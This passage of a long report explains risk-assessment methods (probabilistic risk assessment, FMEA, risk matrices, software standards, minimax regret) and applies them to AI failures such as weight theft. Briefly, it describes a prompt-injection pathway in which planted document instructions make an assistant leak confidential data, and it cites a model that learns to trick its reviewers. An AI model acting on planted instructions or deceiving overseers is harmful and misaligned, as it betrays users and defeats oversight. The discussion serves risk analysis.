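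| The intruder reaches the weights and copies them | 10% of intrusions | 0.1 |
| The theft leads to severe harm | 20% of thefts | 0.02 |

The company should expect 0.02 severe events a year, or one every fifty years.

A *fault tree* runs the other way, from a failure back to its causes, and analysts can use one to find the figure for a single step. Suppose that an intruder can reach the weights in two ways. He can steal an administrator's password and escape the alarm, or he can find an unprotected copy that a researcher has left on another machine. Say that he has a 30 per cent chance of getting the password, a 20 per cent chance of escaping the alarm and a 4 per cent chance of finding a stray copy. The first way needs both parts to succeed, so its chance is 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 per cent. Either way will do, so the chance that he reaches the weights is

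1 − (1 − 0.06)(1 − 0.04) ≈ 0.10

which is the 10 per cent in the table.

This calculation treats the password and the alarm as independent. If the administrator's password also lets the thief switch off the alarm, the first way succeeds 30 per cent of the time. His total chance of reaching the weights rises to 33 per cent, and the expected number of severe events rises from 0.02 to about 0.066 a year. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. The NRC says its analysts pay particular attention to problems that can disable more than one component at once.

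Errors of this size multiply along the chain. If each of the three percentages in the table is three times too low, the true figures are 15, 30 and 60 per cent. The company should then expect 0.54 severe events a year, or roughly one every two years, which is 27 times the original estimate. This assumes that all three errors are in the same direction, whereas independent errors would partly cancel. If the planner is 90 per cent sure that each percentage is within a factor of three of the truth, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the answer has a 90 per cent range of 0.003 to 0.13 events a year, about a factor of seven either way. Analysts often find such ranges by the *Monte Carlo* method, in which a computer picks a random value for each input, works out the answer, and repeats this thousands of times. The errors may not be independent, though,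 because a planner who is overconfident about one step is probably overconfident about the others.

For this reason the NRC presents its results as ranges. When uncertainty is large, regulators can require wider safety margins, or analysts can collect more data and improve their models. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, add that the NRC never bases a decision on PRA results alone.

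Analysts also leave out failures they have not thought of. Critics of an early reactor study said they would never trust a list of possible accidents, because the possibilities are endless. Kaplan and Garrick concede that every list is incomplete, but point out that a risk analysis of any alternative to building reactors would be incomplete too. They suggest adding a category for "other" scenarios and estimating its frequency from the fact that none has happened yet. For example, if AI companies had guarded their weights for a combined thirty years without a theft by some unforeseen route, a given company would probably suffer such a theft less than once in ten years. This estimate offers little reassurance, and even less if thefts can go unnoticed.

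Even a rough tree can help the security chief choose between projects. Suppose one project would cut the share of break-in attempts that succeed from 5 to 2 per cent, and another, at the same price, would cut the chance of severe harm after a theft from 20 to 10 per cent. The first removes 60 per cent of the risk and the second 50 per cent. The comparison holds even if she is badly wrong about the number of attempts or how many intruders reach the weights, because those figures affect both projects equally. They do matter when she compares theft with a different failure, such as distillation.

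If she assumes that a theft will happen, she can drop the number of attempts and the first two percentages. She then has to estimate only the chance of severe harm after a theft, which she put at 20 per cent. If that is three times too low, her answer is three times too low instead of 27 times. But she no longer knows whether to expect such a theft every year or once a century, so she cannot rank it against distillation. Her plan also no longer includes the project to prevent break-ins, which was the better buy. And she may not be able to ignore the earlier steps completely, because the chance of severe harm depends on who is likely to get in.

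### Adapting PRA to AI

Engineers can often look up the failure rate of a pump or valve, but nobody can divide a large AI model into components with known failure rates. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) therefore begin with properties of the whole system. Their method, which they have built into a spreadsheet workbook, takes assessors through four categories: what the system can do, what it knows about dangerous subjects, the tools and access through which it acts, and the parts of society or nature it could damage.

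For each item in these categories, assessors imagine raising it to its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same, and ask what new harms become possible. They look for harms that a system could cause by doing something well, such as planning an attack on infrastructure, or badly, such as misjudging how to run a power plant. They also examine combinations, because cybersecurity knowledge is more dangerous in a system with privileged access to a network. The search covers more than a list of familiar worries, but Wisakanto and colleagues do not claim that it is complete. They deliberately give up some depth on each threat to cover more threats.

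Assessors then trace pathways, both forwards from a property of the system to a harm and backwards from a harm to whatever would make it possible. In one example, an attacker plants a doctored document among the files that an AI assistant consults. The assistant later retrieves the document, acts on the instructions hidden in it and sends confidential data to an outsider. Assessors estimate such chains step by step. A simple version for misuse is

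P(harm) = P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it)

Test results can help estimate the likelihood of a single step in a failure. If testers get past a safety filter in 30 per cent of their attempts, assessors consider how the test conditions differed from ordinary use, then treat the result as partial evidence of how often real users would get past it.

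Since precise figures would be hard to defend, the assessors choose bands. The six severity bands start at one death or $10 million of damage and end at 500 million deaths or more. Most of the likelihood bands cover a factor of ten. The workbook converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9, as in this extract:

| Chance within the period assessed | 700 deaths or more | 500 million deaths or more |
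|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 or higher | 7 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 6 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 5 | 8 |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1 | 6 |

The levels follow expected loss fairly closely. A one-in-100 chance of 700 deaths and a one-in-100-million chance of 500 million deaths are both rated level 6, and their expected losses are 7 and 5 deaths.

The bands also make the result less sensitive to error. If "severe harm" in the weight-theft example means at least 700 deaths, the original estimate of 0.02 events a year gives level 6 for a one-year assessment, and the estimate 27 times higher gives level 7. But this also means that two failures with very different likelihoods can appear next to each other in a planner's ranking.

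Finally, the workbook produces a report card, which shows the highest risk level found in each group of system properties and the highest overall. If team members still disagree after comparing their reasons, they keep the highest estimate that someone can justify. Wisakanto and colleagues chose these rules so that averaging would not dilute the most dangerous pathways and assessors would not underestimate risks. The method therefore estimates likelihoods but combines them pessimistically. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates depend heavily on expert judgement, that another team might not reproduce them exactly, and that a thorough assessment takes a lot of time and expertise. When they published the method, the workbook was still in its first user tests.

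Taking the highest level has its own drawback, because it doesn't add small risks together. The hundred one-in-a-thousand failures described earlier would look no worse on the report card than one of them. To notice how many there were, a company would have to read the table the workbook also produces, which counts the scenarios in each combination of bands.

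## How FMEA and engineering standards rank failures

Most engineers fill in a table, called a *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), rather than build an event tree for every part of a product. The table has one row for each way a part or step could fail. Engineers give each row a few scores out of ten and work on the worst rows first. This takes much less data than a probabilistic risk assessment, but people still have to judge how likely each failure is. Under some engineering standards, which come closer to worst-case planning, engineers leave the likelihood of a software failure out of the ranking.

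### The columns of the table

An FMEA team chooses a process, maps its steps and asks how each step could go wrong. The table below shows two entries that a team at an imaginary AI company might write, with invented scores. Its rows are the columns of the usual form.

| Column | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Keep the model's weights secret | Block dangerous requests |
| Failure mode | An outsider copies the weights | The filter stops working |
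| Effect | The thief runs the model without safeguards | Some users get dangerous answers |
| Cause | A stolen administrator's password | A faulty software update |
| Present controls | An alarm on large transfers | A daily test of the filter |
| Severity | 10 | 5 |
| Occurrence | 1 | 4 |
| Detection | 5 | 5 |
| Risk priority number | 50 | 100 |

The severity score rises with the harm a failure would cause, and the occurrence score rises with its likelihood. The detection score rises as the failure gets harder to detect, from 1 if somebody will almost certainly catch it in time to 10 if almost certainly nobody will. The *risk priority number* (RPN) is the product of the three scores and runs from 1 to 1,000. A last column, left out here, records what the team will do about the failure.

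Teams usually set an RPN limit above which they must act. Based on its own experience, the radiotherapy department in *Safety in MR-enhanced daily adaptive SBRT Radiotherapy* calls an RPN below 125 low and requires staff to reduce any above 250. *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods*, a review of children's hospital care, lists studies that set the limit for high risk at 65, 150 and 212.5, though the study that used 65 scored severity only from 1 to 5. The team in *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* chose 100 partly to keep the number of failures manageable, so its limit depended on the team's available time as well as on the danger.

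Even this simpler method can take more time than staff have. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a six-month hospital trial in which staff proposed 19 topics for analysis and completed eight. They dropped seven because the participants had no time.

### What goes wrong when people multiply scores

The theft's RPN is half that of the broken filter, so it ranks as less urgent, although its severity score is twice as high. If one engineer persuades the team to raise the theft's occurrence score from 1 to 3, its RPN triples to 150 and the order reverses. The budget then depends on whether the team gives a 1 or a 3 to an event that nobody at the company has ever seen.

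The arithmetic would be unsound even if everyone agreed on the scores. The scores are ranks, like places in a race, so they don't show how much worse or more frequent one failure is than another. Suppose each step up the severity scale meant three times the harm, and each step up the occurrence scale meant three times the frequency. The theft is five steps higher in severity and three steps lower in occurrence, so it would do 243 times the harm and happen one twenty-seventh as often. Its expected loss would be nine times that of the broken filter, although its RPN is half as large. (On scales like these, a team should add the scores, because each point multiplies the harm or frequency.) But if each step in severity meant only slightly more harm, the broken filter might be the worse failure, and a team can't tell from the scores alone which is the case.

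Multiplying the scores also makes very different failures look alike. The thousand possible combinations of scores give only 120 different products. Quality Digest (2020) compares a failure with scores of 10, 8 and 3 for severity, occurrence and detection with another that scores 3, 8 and 10. Both have an RPN of 240, but the first can kill a customer and the second causes at most a minor annoyance. The older method used in car manufacturing worked around this by requiring engineers to attend to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN and however unlikely it was.

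### Action Priority looks at severity first

In June 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group, an American trade body, and its German counterpart, the VDA, merged their manuals into a single handbook (AIAG, 2019). One of the main changes, according to VDA QMC's *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook* (2023), is that an *Action Priority* replaces the RPN. Engineers look up their three scores in a table to find whether the priority is high, medium or low. The table gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence and least to detection. If the priority is high, engineers must either propose a better control or write down why the present ones are good enough, according to Relyence's *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), another FMEA standard, has since introduced the same method.

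A lookup table avoids the faulty multiplication because its designers could judge each combination of scores directly. But the theft still gets a low priority, because the handbook's table assigns one to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 and an occurrence of 1, however hard it is to detect. The broken filter gets a low priority too. If the team raises the theft's occurrence to 3, the theft moves to medium priority, ahead of the filter.

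The low rating makes sense for a car part, because the handbook reserves an occurrence of 1 for causes that the design has practically ruled out. No AI company can claim to have practically ruled out theft. A team that rates a catastrophe's occurrence as 1 merely because it has never happened will set it aside under the new method, as it did under the old one.

### Cox's case against risk matrices

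A *risk matrix* is simpler than an FMEA and even more common. It is a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other, and each cell has a rating or a colour, often green, yellow or red. Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) examined the mathematics and found that these ratings often do not reflect an underlying numerical ranking, although Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) notes a widespread belief that they do. Cox also pointed out that hardly anyone had rigorously tested whether matrices improve decisions, even though national and international standards had encouraged organisations to adopt them.

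Cox began by requiring only that every risk in a red cell have a larger expected loss than every risk in a green cell. This means a red cell cannot share a side with a green one. Expected loss changes along a shared side, so a green risk near the upper end would have a larger expected loss than a red risk near the lower end. If the lowest band of likelihood goes down to zero, no cell in it can be red either, however severe the harm, because each cell would contain risks with almost no expected loss. Two more requirements of this kind leave very few ways to colour a small matrix.

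Wide likelihood bands cause matrices in use to rank smaller risks above larger ones. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats Cox's example about fuel leaks, which comes from an old American military standard. The current edition, the US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), has the same weakness. In its example figures, "remote" covers likelihoods from one in a million to one in a thousand. A remote accident costing $10 million is a "serious" risk, and a remote accident costing $9 million is a "medium" one. If the first has a chance of two in a million and the second a chance of nine in ten thousand, their expected losses are $20 and $8,100, so the "medium" risk is about 400 times larger. Giving catastrophes extra weight would not justify this order, because the two accidents are almost equally bad.

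Risk matrices do worst when severe failures are rare and mild ones are common, which is the usual pattern among AI failures. For example, a matrix might rate a risk "low" if its likelihood and severity are both below 0.5 and "medium" if one is above, with severity measured as a share of the worst possible loss. If the likelihood and severity of every hazard add up to 0.75, a hazard with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is rated "low" and has an expected loss of 0.14, while one with a likelihood of 0.1 and a severity of 0.65 is rated "medium" and has an expected loss of 0.065. Every "low" hazard in this set has a higher expected loss than every "medium" one, so a manager would set better priorities by choosing at random than by using the matrix.

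Defenders of risk matrices accept much of this criticism. Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, agrees that matrices can mislead, especially in inexperienced or biased hands, but values them for keeping a workshop on track and starting a discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. He also objects that critics study a poorly defined matrix apart from the information that people feed into it. This objection is fair for Cox's artificial cases but weaker for the $20 accident, where the inputs were exact and the matrix lost the information. Narrower bands can limit the damage. If each band covers a factor of ten, as most of the likelihood bands do in the workbook by Wisakanto and colleagues, a reversal can still happen, but it is smaller than it would be with bands that cover a factor of a thousand.

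### Standards that leave out the likelihood of software failure

FMEA and risk matrices were both developed around machinery, where engineers can often count failures. Pumps wear out, and engineers at a factory with a thousand identical pumps soon learn how many fail in a year. Software faults come from mistakes in the design or code rather than from wear, and every copy contains the same ones. A faulty program works until it meets the conditions that expose the mistake, and any copy that meets them fails in the same way. The chance of failure therefore depends on how often users create those conditions. Each repair also changes the program, so its past record is an uncertain guide to the next version.

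The international standard IEC 62304, first published in 2006, requires manufacturers to classify medical software by the injury its failure could cause. Software is in class C if its failure could cause death or serious injury, class B if it could cause a lesser injury, and class A if it could cause none. The class determines how strict the development process must be. According to the Johner Institute, which advises makers of medical devices, the 2006 edition required manufacturers to assume a 100 per cent probability that the software would malfunction in a way that led to the hazard.

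Team-NB's *Frequently Asked Questions related to the Implementation of EN 62304:2006* (2013) gives an example of a small fault leading to great harm. A program flips a medical image, and the doctor mistakes left for right and amputates the wrong leg. The manufacturer cannot get a lower safety class by arguing that the program will rarely flip an image or that a doctor will check the result. Under the 2006 edition, only a hardware safeguard could lower the class, and only by one step.

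In a question in the same document, one manufacturer complains that an auditor can always think of some very improbable story that ends in serious injury, so most diagnostic software ends up in class C. The definition of serious injury made such stories easier to construct, since it covered injuries that software caused "directly or indirectly". IEC's *Amendment 1* (2015) deleted those words and introduced what it calls a risk-based approach.

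The amendment kept the worst-case assumption that the probability of a software failure "shall be assumed to be 1", but clarified that it applies only when manufacturers choose a safety class. They follow a decision tree, which LDRA's *IEC 62304 Technical Briefing* reproduces. They start from class C, assume the software has failed, and estimate whether safeguards outside the software would keep the resulting risk acceptable.

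Georg Heidenreich, who followed the committee's discussions, says that the 100 per cent failure probability was meant only for classification, not for deciding whether a risk was acceptable. Many readers took it more broadly. The Johner Institute calls that reading unworkable for software without a hardware safeguard, because the risk would then rarely be acceptable. It suggests that makers who develop and test new software properly can assume a failure chance of at most one in a hundred per use, and a chance at least ten times lower for proven software. These are rules of thumb, and a regulator would want evidence for them in each case.

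The next edition may bring likelihood back into the classification. According to slides from Qualio, a software company, the draft replaces the three classes with two levels of rigour. A manufacturer could use the lower level if the software was very unlikely to contribute to harm, or if the harm was negligible. The wording may change. The Johner Institute wrote in July 2026 that the working group had received nearly 1,500 comments on its 2025 draft, and that publication might not come until 2029.

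MIL-STD-882E uses the ordinary risk matrix for the system as a whole, but for software it replaces likelihood with how much control the software has. It says that the chance of a single software function failing is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot come from historical data. The numbers in the resulting table set how much checking the software needs, with 1 requiring the most.

| What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
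|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts alone, with no chance for anyone or anything to intervene safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Acts alone, but independent safeguards have time to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Issues commands that somebody or something else must complete | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Informs an operator, who need not act to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Has no role in safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At level 1, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At level 2 they may skip the code analysis, at level 3 they may also skip the design analysis, and at level 4 they need only run safety tests. Level 5 requires none of this work. If a contractor leaves out the work for level 1, the programme must record a high risk, even if nobody has found a fault, and its manager must either pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of the risk.

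This scheme suits AI agents fairly well, because engineers can see what a system controls more easily than they can predict how often it will err. The same model would belong in the top row if it ran a power plant alone and in the fourth row if it only advised an engineer. But the table was built around accidents with hardware. A chatbot that helped someone make a weapon would control no hardware, and the amount of control a model has doesn't indicate how likely a thief is to steal its weights. A company that used this table alone to rank threats could rank both far too low.

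### FMEA on AI systems

Engineers have begun to use FMEA on AI, often to find failures and match them with controls. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes an "AI-FMEA" that connects each failure mode with its typical causes, the signals that reveal it and the controls that limit it. The failures range from mislabelled training data to unannounced changes in an outside tool's format, and the causes include unclear rules about whom to alert. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) cites a related method from 2025, ML FMEA, which examines the steps in building a machine-learning system for safety-critical use.

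In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, a team of medical physicists, software developers and quality engineers looked for failures in the Radiation Planning Assistant, a radiotherapy planning tool. Earlier studies had listed some, and each team member asked a language model of their choice for more. They deliberately used different models and prompts because they wanted as many ideas as possible and did not need repeatable answers. This is a sensible way to find more failures, but the team still has to rank them. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reports that language models score severity, occurrence and detection inconsistently, and that people need to check the scores.

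The scoring is especially fragile for the failures that worry alignment researchers most. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of a model that learns during training to trick its human reviewers and later takes harmful actions. It rates the severity as catastrophic, the occurrence as "low but non-zero" and the chance of detection as extremely low. Severity and detection might then each score 10. With an occurrence score of 1, 2 or 3, the RPN would be 100, 200 or 300. Under the radiotherapy department's limits, these would be low, medium and high risks respectively, so the rating would depend entirely on the occurrence score, for which the team had the least evidence.

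People also disagree about severity, even though it seems easier to judge. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three mental health experts scored AI replies on several scales. Two of these, severity and likelihood of harm, are also used in an FMEA, though the study itself was not one. On severity, only about 19 per cent of the variation in a single expert's scores reflected real differences between the replies, and by another measure the experts' agreement was no better than chance. They disagreed most about the highest-stakes replies, and they disagreed systematically, because they held different views of what an AI should do for a patient.

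Doctors agreed little better in *Retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability in text-based radiology question answering*. Three of them rated the harm 572 wrong answers to radiology questions would do as low, moderate or high. Their agreement was 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

FMEA teams usually discuss such differences until they agree on one score. In the study of surface-guided radiotherapy, which did not involve AI, two physicists scored every failure independently and then agreed on final scores with their colleagues. They did not formally record how far apart their initial scores were, so a reader who sees an RPN of 100 cannot tell whether both physicists started there or one started at 40 and the other at 250.

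## How wrong an estimate must be before worst-case planning does better

An FMEA team that gives a rare catastrophe an occurrence score of 1 when it should be 3 may spend its budget on the wrong failure. A planner who ignores likelihoods avoids that mistake but will overspend on failures that hardly ever happen. Which mistake is worse depends on how wrong the estimate is, and a small invented example can show the point where the two plans do equally well.

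### Dividing six units of effort

A company faces three failures. All costs and losses are in millions of dollars.

| Failure | Cost if it happens | Estimated likelihood this year | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 |
| B | 100 | 0.05 | 5 |
| C | 100 | 0.02 | 2 |

The company has six units of effort, and each unit halves the damage that a failure would do. A failure that receives *x* units therefore keeps a share *r* = 2⁻ˣ of its original cost. (Effort that only made a failure rarer would be worthless to someone who assumes that it will happen, like the stronger locks in the weight-theft example.) With *p* for likelihood and *c* for cost, the estimator looks for the division of effort that minimises

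*p*₁*c*₁*r*₁ + *p*₂*c*₂*r*₂ + *p*₃*c*₃*r*₃

The worst-case planner leaves out the likelihoods and minimises the largest remaining cost:

max(*c*₁*r*₁, *c*₂*r*₂, *c*₃*r*₃)

The estimator divides her effort best by following a rule of *equal marginal returns*. She should move effort from one failure to another whenever it would prevent more expected loss there, and stop when no move helps. Suppose she assigns whole units. The first goes to B, where it prevents 2.5 of expected loss, compared with 1 for C and 0.5 for A. After three units on B and one on C, another unit would prevent about 0.3 on B but 0.5 on either A or C, so A and C get one each. If she can split units, she does slightly better with 0.89 on A, 3.21 on B and 1.89 on C. Each failure then has an expected loss of 0.54, for a total of 1.62.

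The worst-case planner puts each unit of effort into whichever failure would currently do the most damage. Four units reduce the damage from A from 1,000 to 62.5, which is less than B or C would do, so the last two units go to B and C. If units can be split, he puts 4.21 into A and 0.89 into each of the others, and any of the three would then do 53.9 in damage. An estimator who thought all three equally likely would divide the effort the same way. Under the likelihoods in the table, his plan leaves an expected loss of 3.82, more than twice that of the estimator who plans with those likelihoods.

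### The break-even point

Now suppose that A's true likelihood is 0.1, a hundred times the estimate. The estimator's plan leaves an expected loss of 54.9, nearly all of it from A, while the worst-case plan leaves 9.2. More generally, if A is *k* times as likely as she thought, the two losses are

estimator: 0.54 × (*k* + 2)

worst-case planner: 0.54 × (0.1*k* + 7)

The worst-case plan and the estimator's plan do equally well when *k* is about 5.6, which makes A's true likelihood about 1 in 180. If A is more likely than that, the worst-case plan does better. In the weight-theft example, three modest errors in the same direction made the estimate 27 times too low, so an error of a factor of 5.6 is not hard to make.

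Even if the estimator is probably right, a small chance of a large error can be enough to favour the worst-case plan, because expected loss rises linearly with A's likelihood. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that A's likelihood is 0.001, as she estimates, and a 10 per cent chance that it is 0.1. The average likelihood is then 0.0109, almost eleven times her estimate, and the expected loss is 6.95 under her plan and 4.36 under the worst-case plan. The worst-case plan does better whenever the chance of this hundredfold error is above 4.6 per cent.

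She can do better than either of the other plans by using A's average likelihood, 0.0109. She then spends 3.19 units on A, 2.07 on B and 0.74 on C, and her average loss is 3.58. So the argument for ignoring likelihoods is strong when an estimator treats her best guess as certain, but weaker when she allows for her own errors. It becomes somewhat stronger again if she has no sound way to estimate how likely a hundredfold error is.

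### What the result depends on

The amount of harm A would cause does not affect the break-even point, as long as both planners give every failure some effort. If that harm doubled, both would move the same two-thirds of a unit of effort to A. The plans differ because the estimated likelihoods differ from one another. If the estimator thought all three failures equally likely, she and the worst-case planner would divide their effort the same way.

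The direction of the error matters too. If A is rarer than the estimator thought, her plan's advantage grows. If B is twice as likely as she thought, her plan leaves a loss of 2.2 and the worst-case plan leaves 6.5, because the worst-case planner moved most of his effort away from B. If all three estimates are too low by the same factor, her plan is still the best, since only the relative likelihoods affect it. Worst-case planning protects only against underestimating the rare, severe failure by more than the others. This error is plausible because people have the least experience of such failures, but the worst-case planner has to make a case for it.

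A lower estimate of A raises the factor of error needed to break even. If the estimator had put A at 1 in 10,000, she would have spent nothing on it, and her estimate would have to be too low by a factor of about 31 before the worst-case plan did better. Even with an error that large, the true likelihood would be only 0.3 per cent.

The example also assumes that effort has diminishing returns. If each unit instead removed a fixed quarter of a failure's original damage, the estimator would finish B before starting on C and never reach A, and the break-even factor would fall to 4.3. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, studied linear returns like these and found that a planner who faces chance events should concentrate on the sites where money does the most good. They reach a different answer for an opponent who chooses where to strike, which the next section covers.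 They also found that dividing a budget proportionally, a common practice, is not the best policy in either case. With diminishing returns, this practice does little harm, since dividing the six units in proportion to expected loss leaves 1.67, compared with the estimator's 1.62.

### Planning for a range of likelihoods

Many planners can't give A a single likelihood but don't want to ignore likelihood either. They might put it between 0.001 and 0.1. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) gives a rule for choosing with a set of probabilities. The planner works out the expected result of each option under every probability in the set, and chooses the option whose lowest expected result is highest.

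Gilboa and Schmeidler start from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and another holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. People who can win $100 by naming the colour of a drawn ball don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the urn whose mixture they know. No single probability can explain this, because they would have to think black and red are each less likely than a half in the unknown urn, and the two probabilities must add up to one. The pattern makes sense if people consider every possible mixture in the unknown urn and judge each bet by the mixture that would be worst for it.

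The paper proves that anyone whose preferences meet five conditions behaves as though following this rule with some set of probabilities. One condition is that a mix of two equally attractive options is never less attractive than either one. For example, someone betting on the unknown urn can hedge by tossing a coin to choose the colour, which gives an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains. Critics of the rule need to identify which condition they reject.

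The rule covers both planners as special cases. If the set contains only one probability distribution, the planner is an ordinary estimator. If she assumes that exactly one failure will happen, and the set includes every possible distribution over which one it will be, she is the worst-case planner. Between these extremes, the result depends on how wide she makes the set, which the theorem does not specify.

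In the three-failure example, a higher likelihood for A is always worse, so she plans for the top of her range, 0.1. She spends 5.16 units on A, 0.84 on B and none on C. The expected loss is 7.6 if A's likelihood is 0.1 and 4.8 if it is 0.001. She spends more on A than the worst-case planner does because she combines a pessimistic figure for A with ordinary estimates for B and C. Her plan is very sensitive to the top of the range. If she had set it at 0.01, she would have spent only 3.11 units on A. A colleague who wanted more money for A would only have to argue that a somewhat higher figure was possible.

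### Minimising regret

*Minimax regret* is another rule for a planner with a range of likelihoods. The *regret* of a plan is the difference between its loss and the loss of the best plan for the likelihood that turns out to be true. The planner chooses the plan whose largest regret over the range is smallest. In the example, the best possible loss is 1.6 if A's likelihood is 0.001 and 7.6 if it is 0.1.

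| Plan | Units on A, B and C | Loss at 0.001 | Loss at 0.1 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimator | 0.89, 3.21, 1.89 | 1.6 | 54.9 | 47.3 |
| Worst-case planner | 4.21, 0.89, 0.89 | 3.8 | 9.2 | 2.2 |
| Maxmin over the range | 5.16, 0.84, 0 | 4.8 | 7.6 | 3.2 |
| Minimax regret | 4.05, 1.64, 0.31 | 3.3 | 9.3 | 1.7 |

The minimax-regret plan has the same regret, 1.7, at both ends of the range. An estimator who put A's likelihood at about 2.7 per cent would divide the effort the same way. The worst-case planner's division is fairly close to this one in this case, but partly by luck, because he would have chosen the same plan for any range.

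Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, favours minimax regret because a plan whose largest regret is small is never far from the best available. He uses it to choose between two treatments when nobody knows which is better. Suppose a company can fit its many similar systems with either of two safeguards. The new one might be better by as much as 30, or the old one by as much as 10. By Manski's formula, the company should fit the new one to 30/(30 + 10), or three-quarters, of the systems. Its regret is then at most 7.5, whichever safeguard is better. Its regret could reach 10 if it used only the new one, or 30 if it used only the old one. A planner who maximised the average result would use only one safeguard unless the two averages were equal.

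Manski has also applied the rule to climate policy. Climate models disagree about future warming, and researchers usually average their forecasts although they have no agreed way to weight them. *Credible Climate Planning Under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2026) recommends minimising the largest regret across the models instead. Manski argues that this avoids both assigning each model an arbitrary probability and the "extreme conservatism" of planning only for the worst.

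In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese was in the top-left corner, so a mouse could get a high average score by always running there, without learning to look for cheese. Ordinary training, which aims for a high average score, produced such mice until about 10 per cent of the mazes had the cheese somewhere else. Methods that gave the mouse more practice on mazes where its regret was high all worked when only 1 per cent of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere, and some worked with fewer.

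Training the mouse on the mazes with the lowest scores, which is pure maximin, did not make it competent in any maze. Some mazes had no route to the cheese. Every mouse scores zero in these, so they are always among the worst cases, but practising on them teaches a mouse nothing. Regret is zero in an impossible maze, because no mouse could have done better.

A company can have the same problem. Suppose it adds to its list a failure D, which would cause a loss of 10,000 that no effort can reduce. The largest remaining loss is then 10,000 however the worst-case planner divides the six units, so every division is equally good by his rule. He has to exclude D before the rule can help him choose. D makes no difference to someone minimising regret, because it adds the same loss to every plan.

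Regret is hard to calculate because the planner must know how well the best plan would have done. In a harder game with keys and chests, one method tested by Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimated the best possible score from the agent's best score so far. That estimate was poor, and the method did worse than ordinary training. Minimising the largest regret also doesn't always give a single answer. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) examines policy choices in which even unlimited data might not reveal the better option. If the data leave enough uncertainty, infinitely many decision rules minimise the largest regret, and they can recommend quite different policies from the same data.

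Montiel Olea and colleagues also prove that in these problems no decision rule, however odd, is beaten by another in every possible situation. We therefore can't choose between rules by showing that one is always at least as good as another. In the three-failure example, too, each plan in the table is better than each of the others for some likelihood of A.

### Where effort changes the odds most

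So far, effort on a failure has done the most good at the start, when it halves the whole of the damage. Some problems are different, because a defence may stay weak until someone has closed nearly all of its holes. For problems like this, people often describe the chance of success with a *logistic curve*:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(progress − difficulty))

The curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Its slope, which measures how much a little more progress raises the chance of success, P, is P(1 − P). The slope is 0.25 when P is 50 per cent and 0.0099, about 25 times less, when P is 1 or 99 per cent.

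*Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies the curve to a company that builds trading drones and whose leader does not take security seriously. An investor hopes that good advice could raise the project's chance of being secure from 0 to 10 per cent. A security expert replies that effort multiplies the odds rather than adding percentage points. If the odds against the project are a million to one and advice multiplies the odds of success by five, the odds against it become 200,000 to one, and the project is still hopeless. The expert would help a project with a 15 per cent chance, because multiplying its odds by five would raise that chance to 47 per cent.

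*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* argues that working on cases worse than one expects can have more marginal impact, and this argument rests on the same curve. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that AI alignment is easy and people will succeed 99 times in 100, and a 10 per cent chance that it is hard and they will succeed half the time. A little progress that helps only in the hard case is worth 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.025, while the same progress in the easy case is worth 0.9 × 0.0099, or about 0.009. She should therefore work on the hard case, although it is nine times less likely. If she thought the hard case had less than about a 4 per cent chance, she should work on the easy one instead.

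Her reasoning needs an estimate at every step, although it sounds like worst-case planning, and it leads her to the middle of the curve. If people had only a 1 per cent chance of success in the hard case, her work there would do as little good as in the easy case, so she would have no reason to prefer it. By the same argument, someone who thinks failure is more likely than success should prepare for situations better than the one they expect.

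The curve also shows a weakness in the three-failure example. The worst-case planner's 4.21 units on A greatly reduce the damage if each unit halves it. If A is like the drone company, those units may do almost nothing, and he would have done better to spend them on B. Before arguing about A's likelihood, it is worth asking an engineer whether modest effort would reduce the harm at all.

### When to buy information first

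A planner who is unsure how likely A is can also spend some of her budget on finding out. In *Information Collection*, de Neufville recommends considering a test stage before any major commitment, such as a trial plant before a full-sized one. A test is worth at most the *expected value of perfect information*, which is the planner's expected loss if she decides now minus her expected loss if she learns the truth first.

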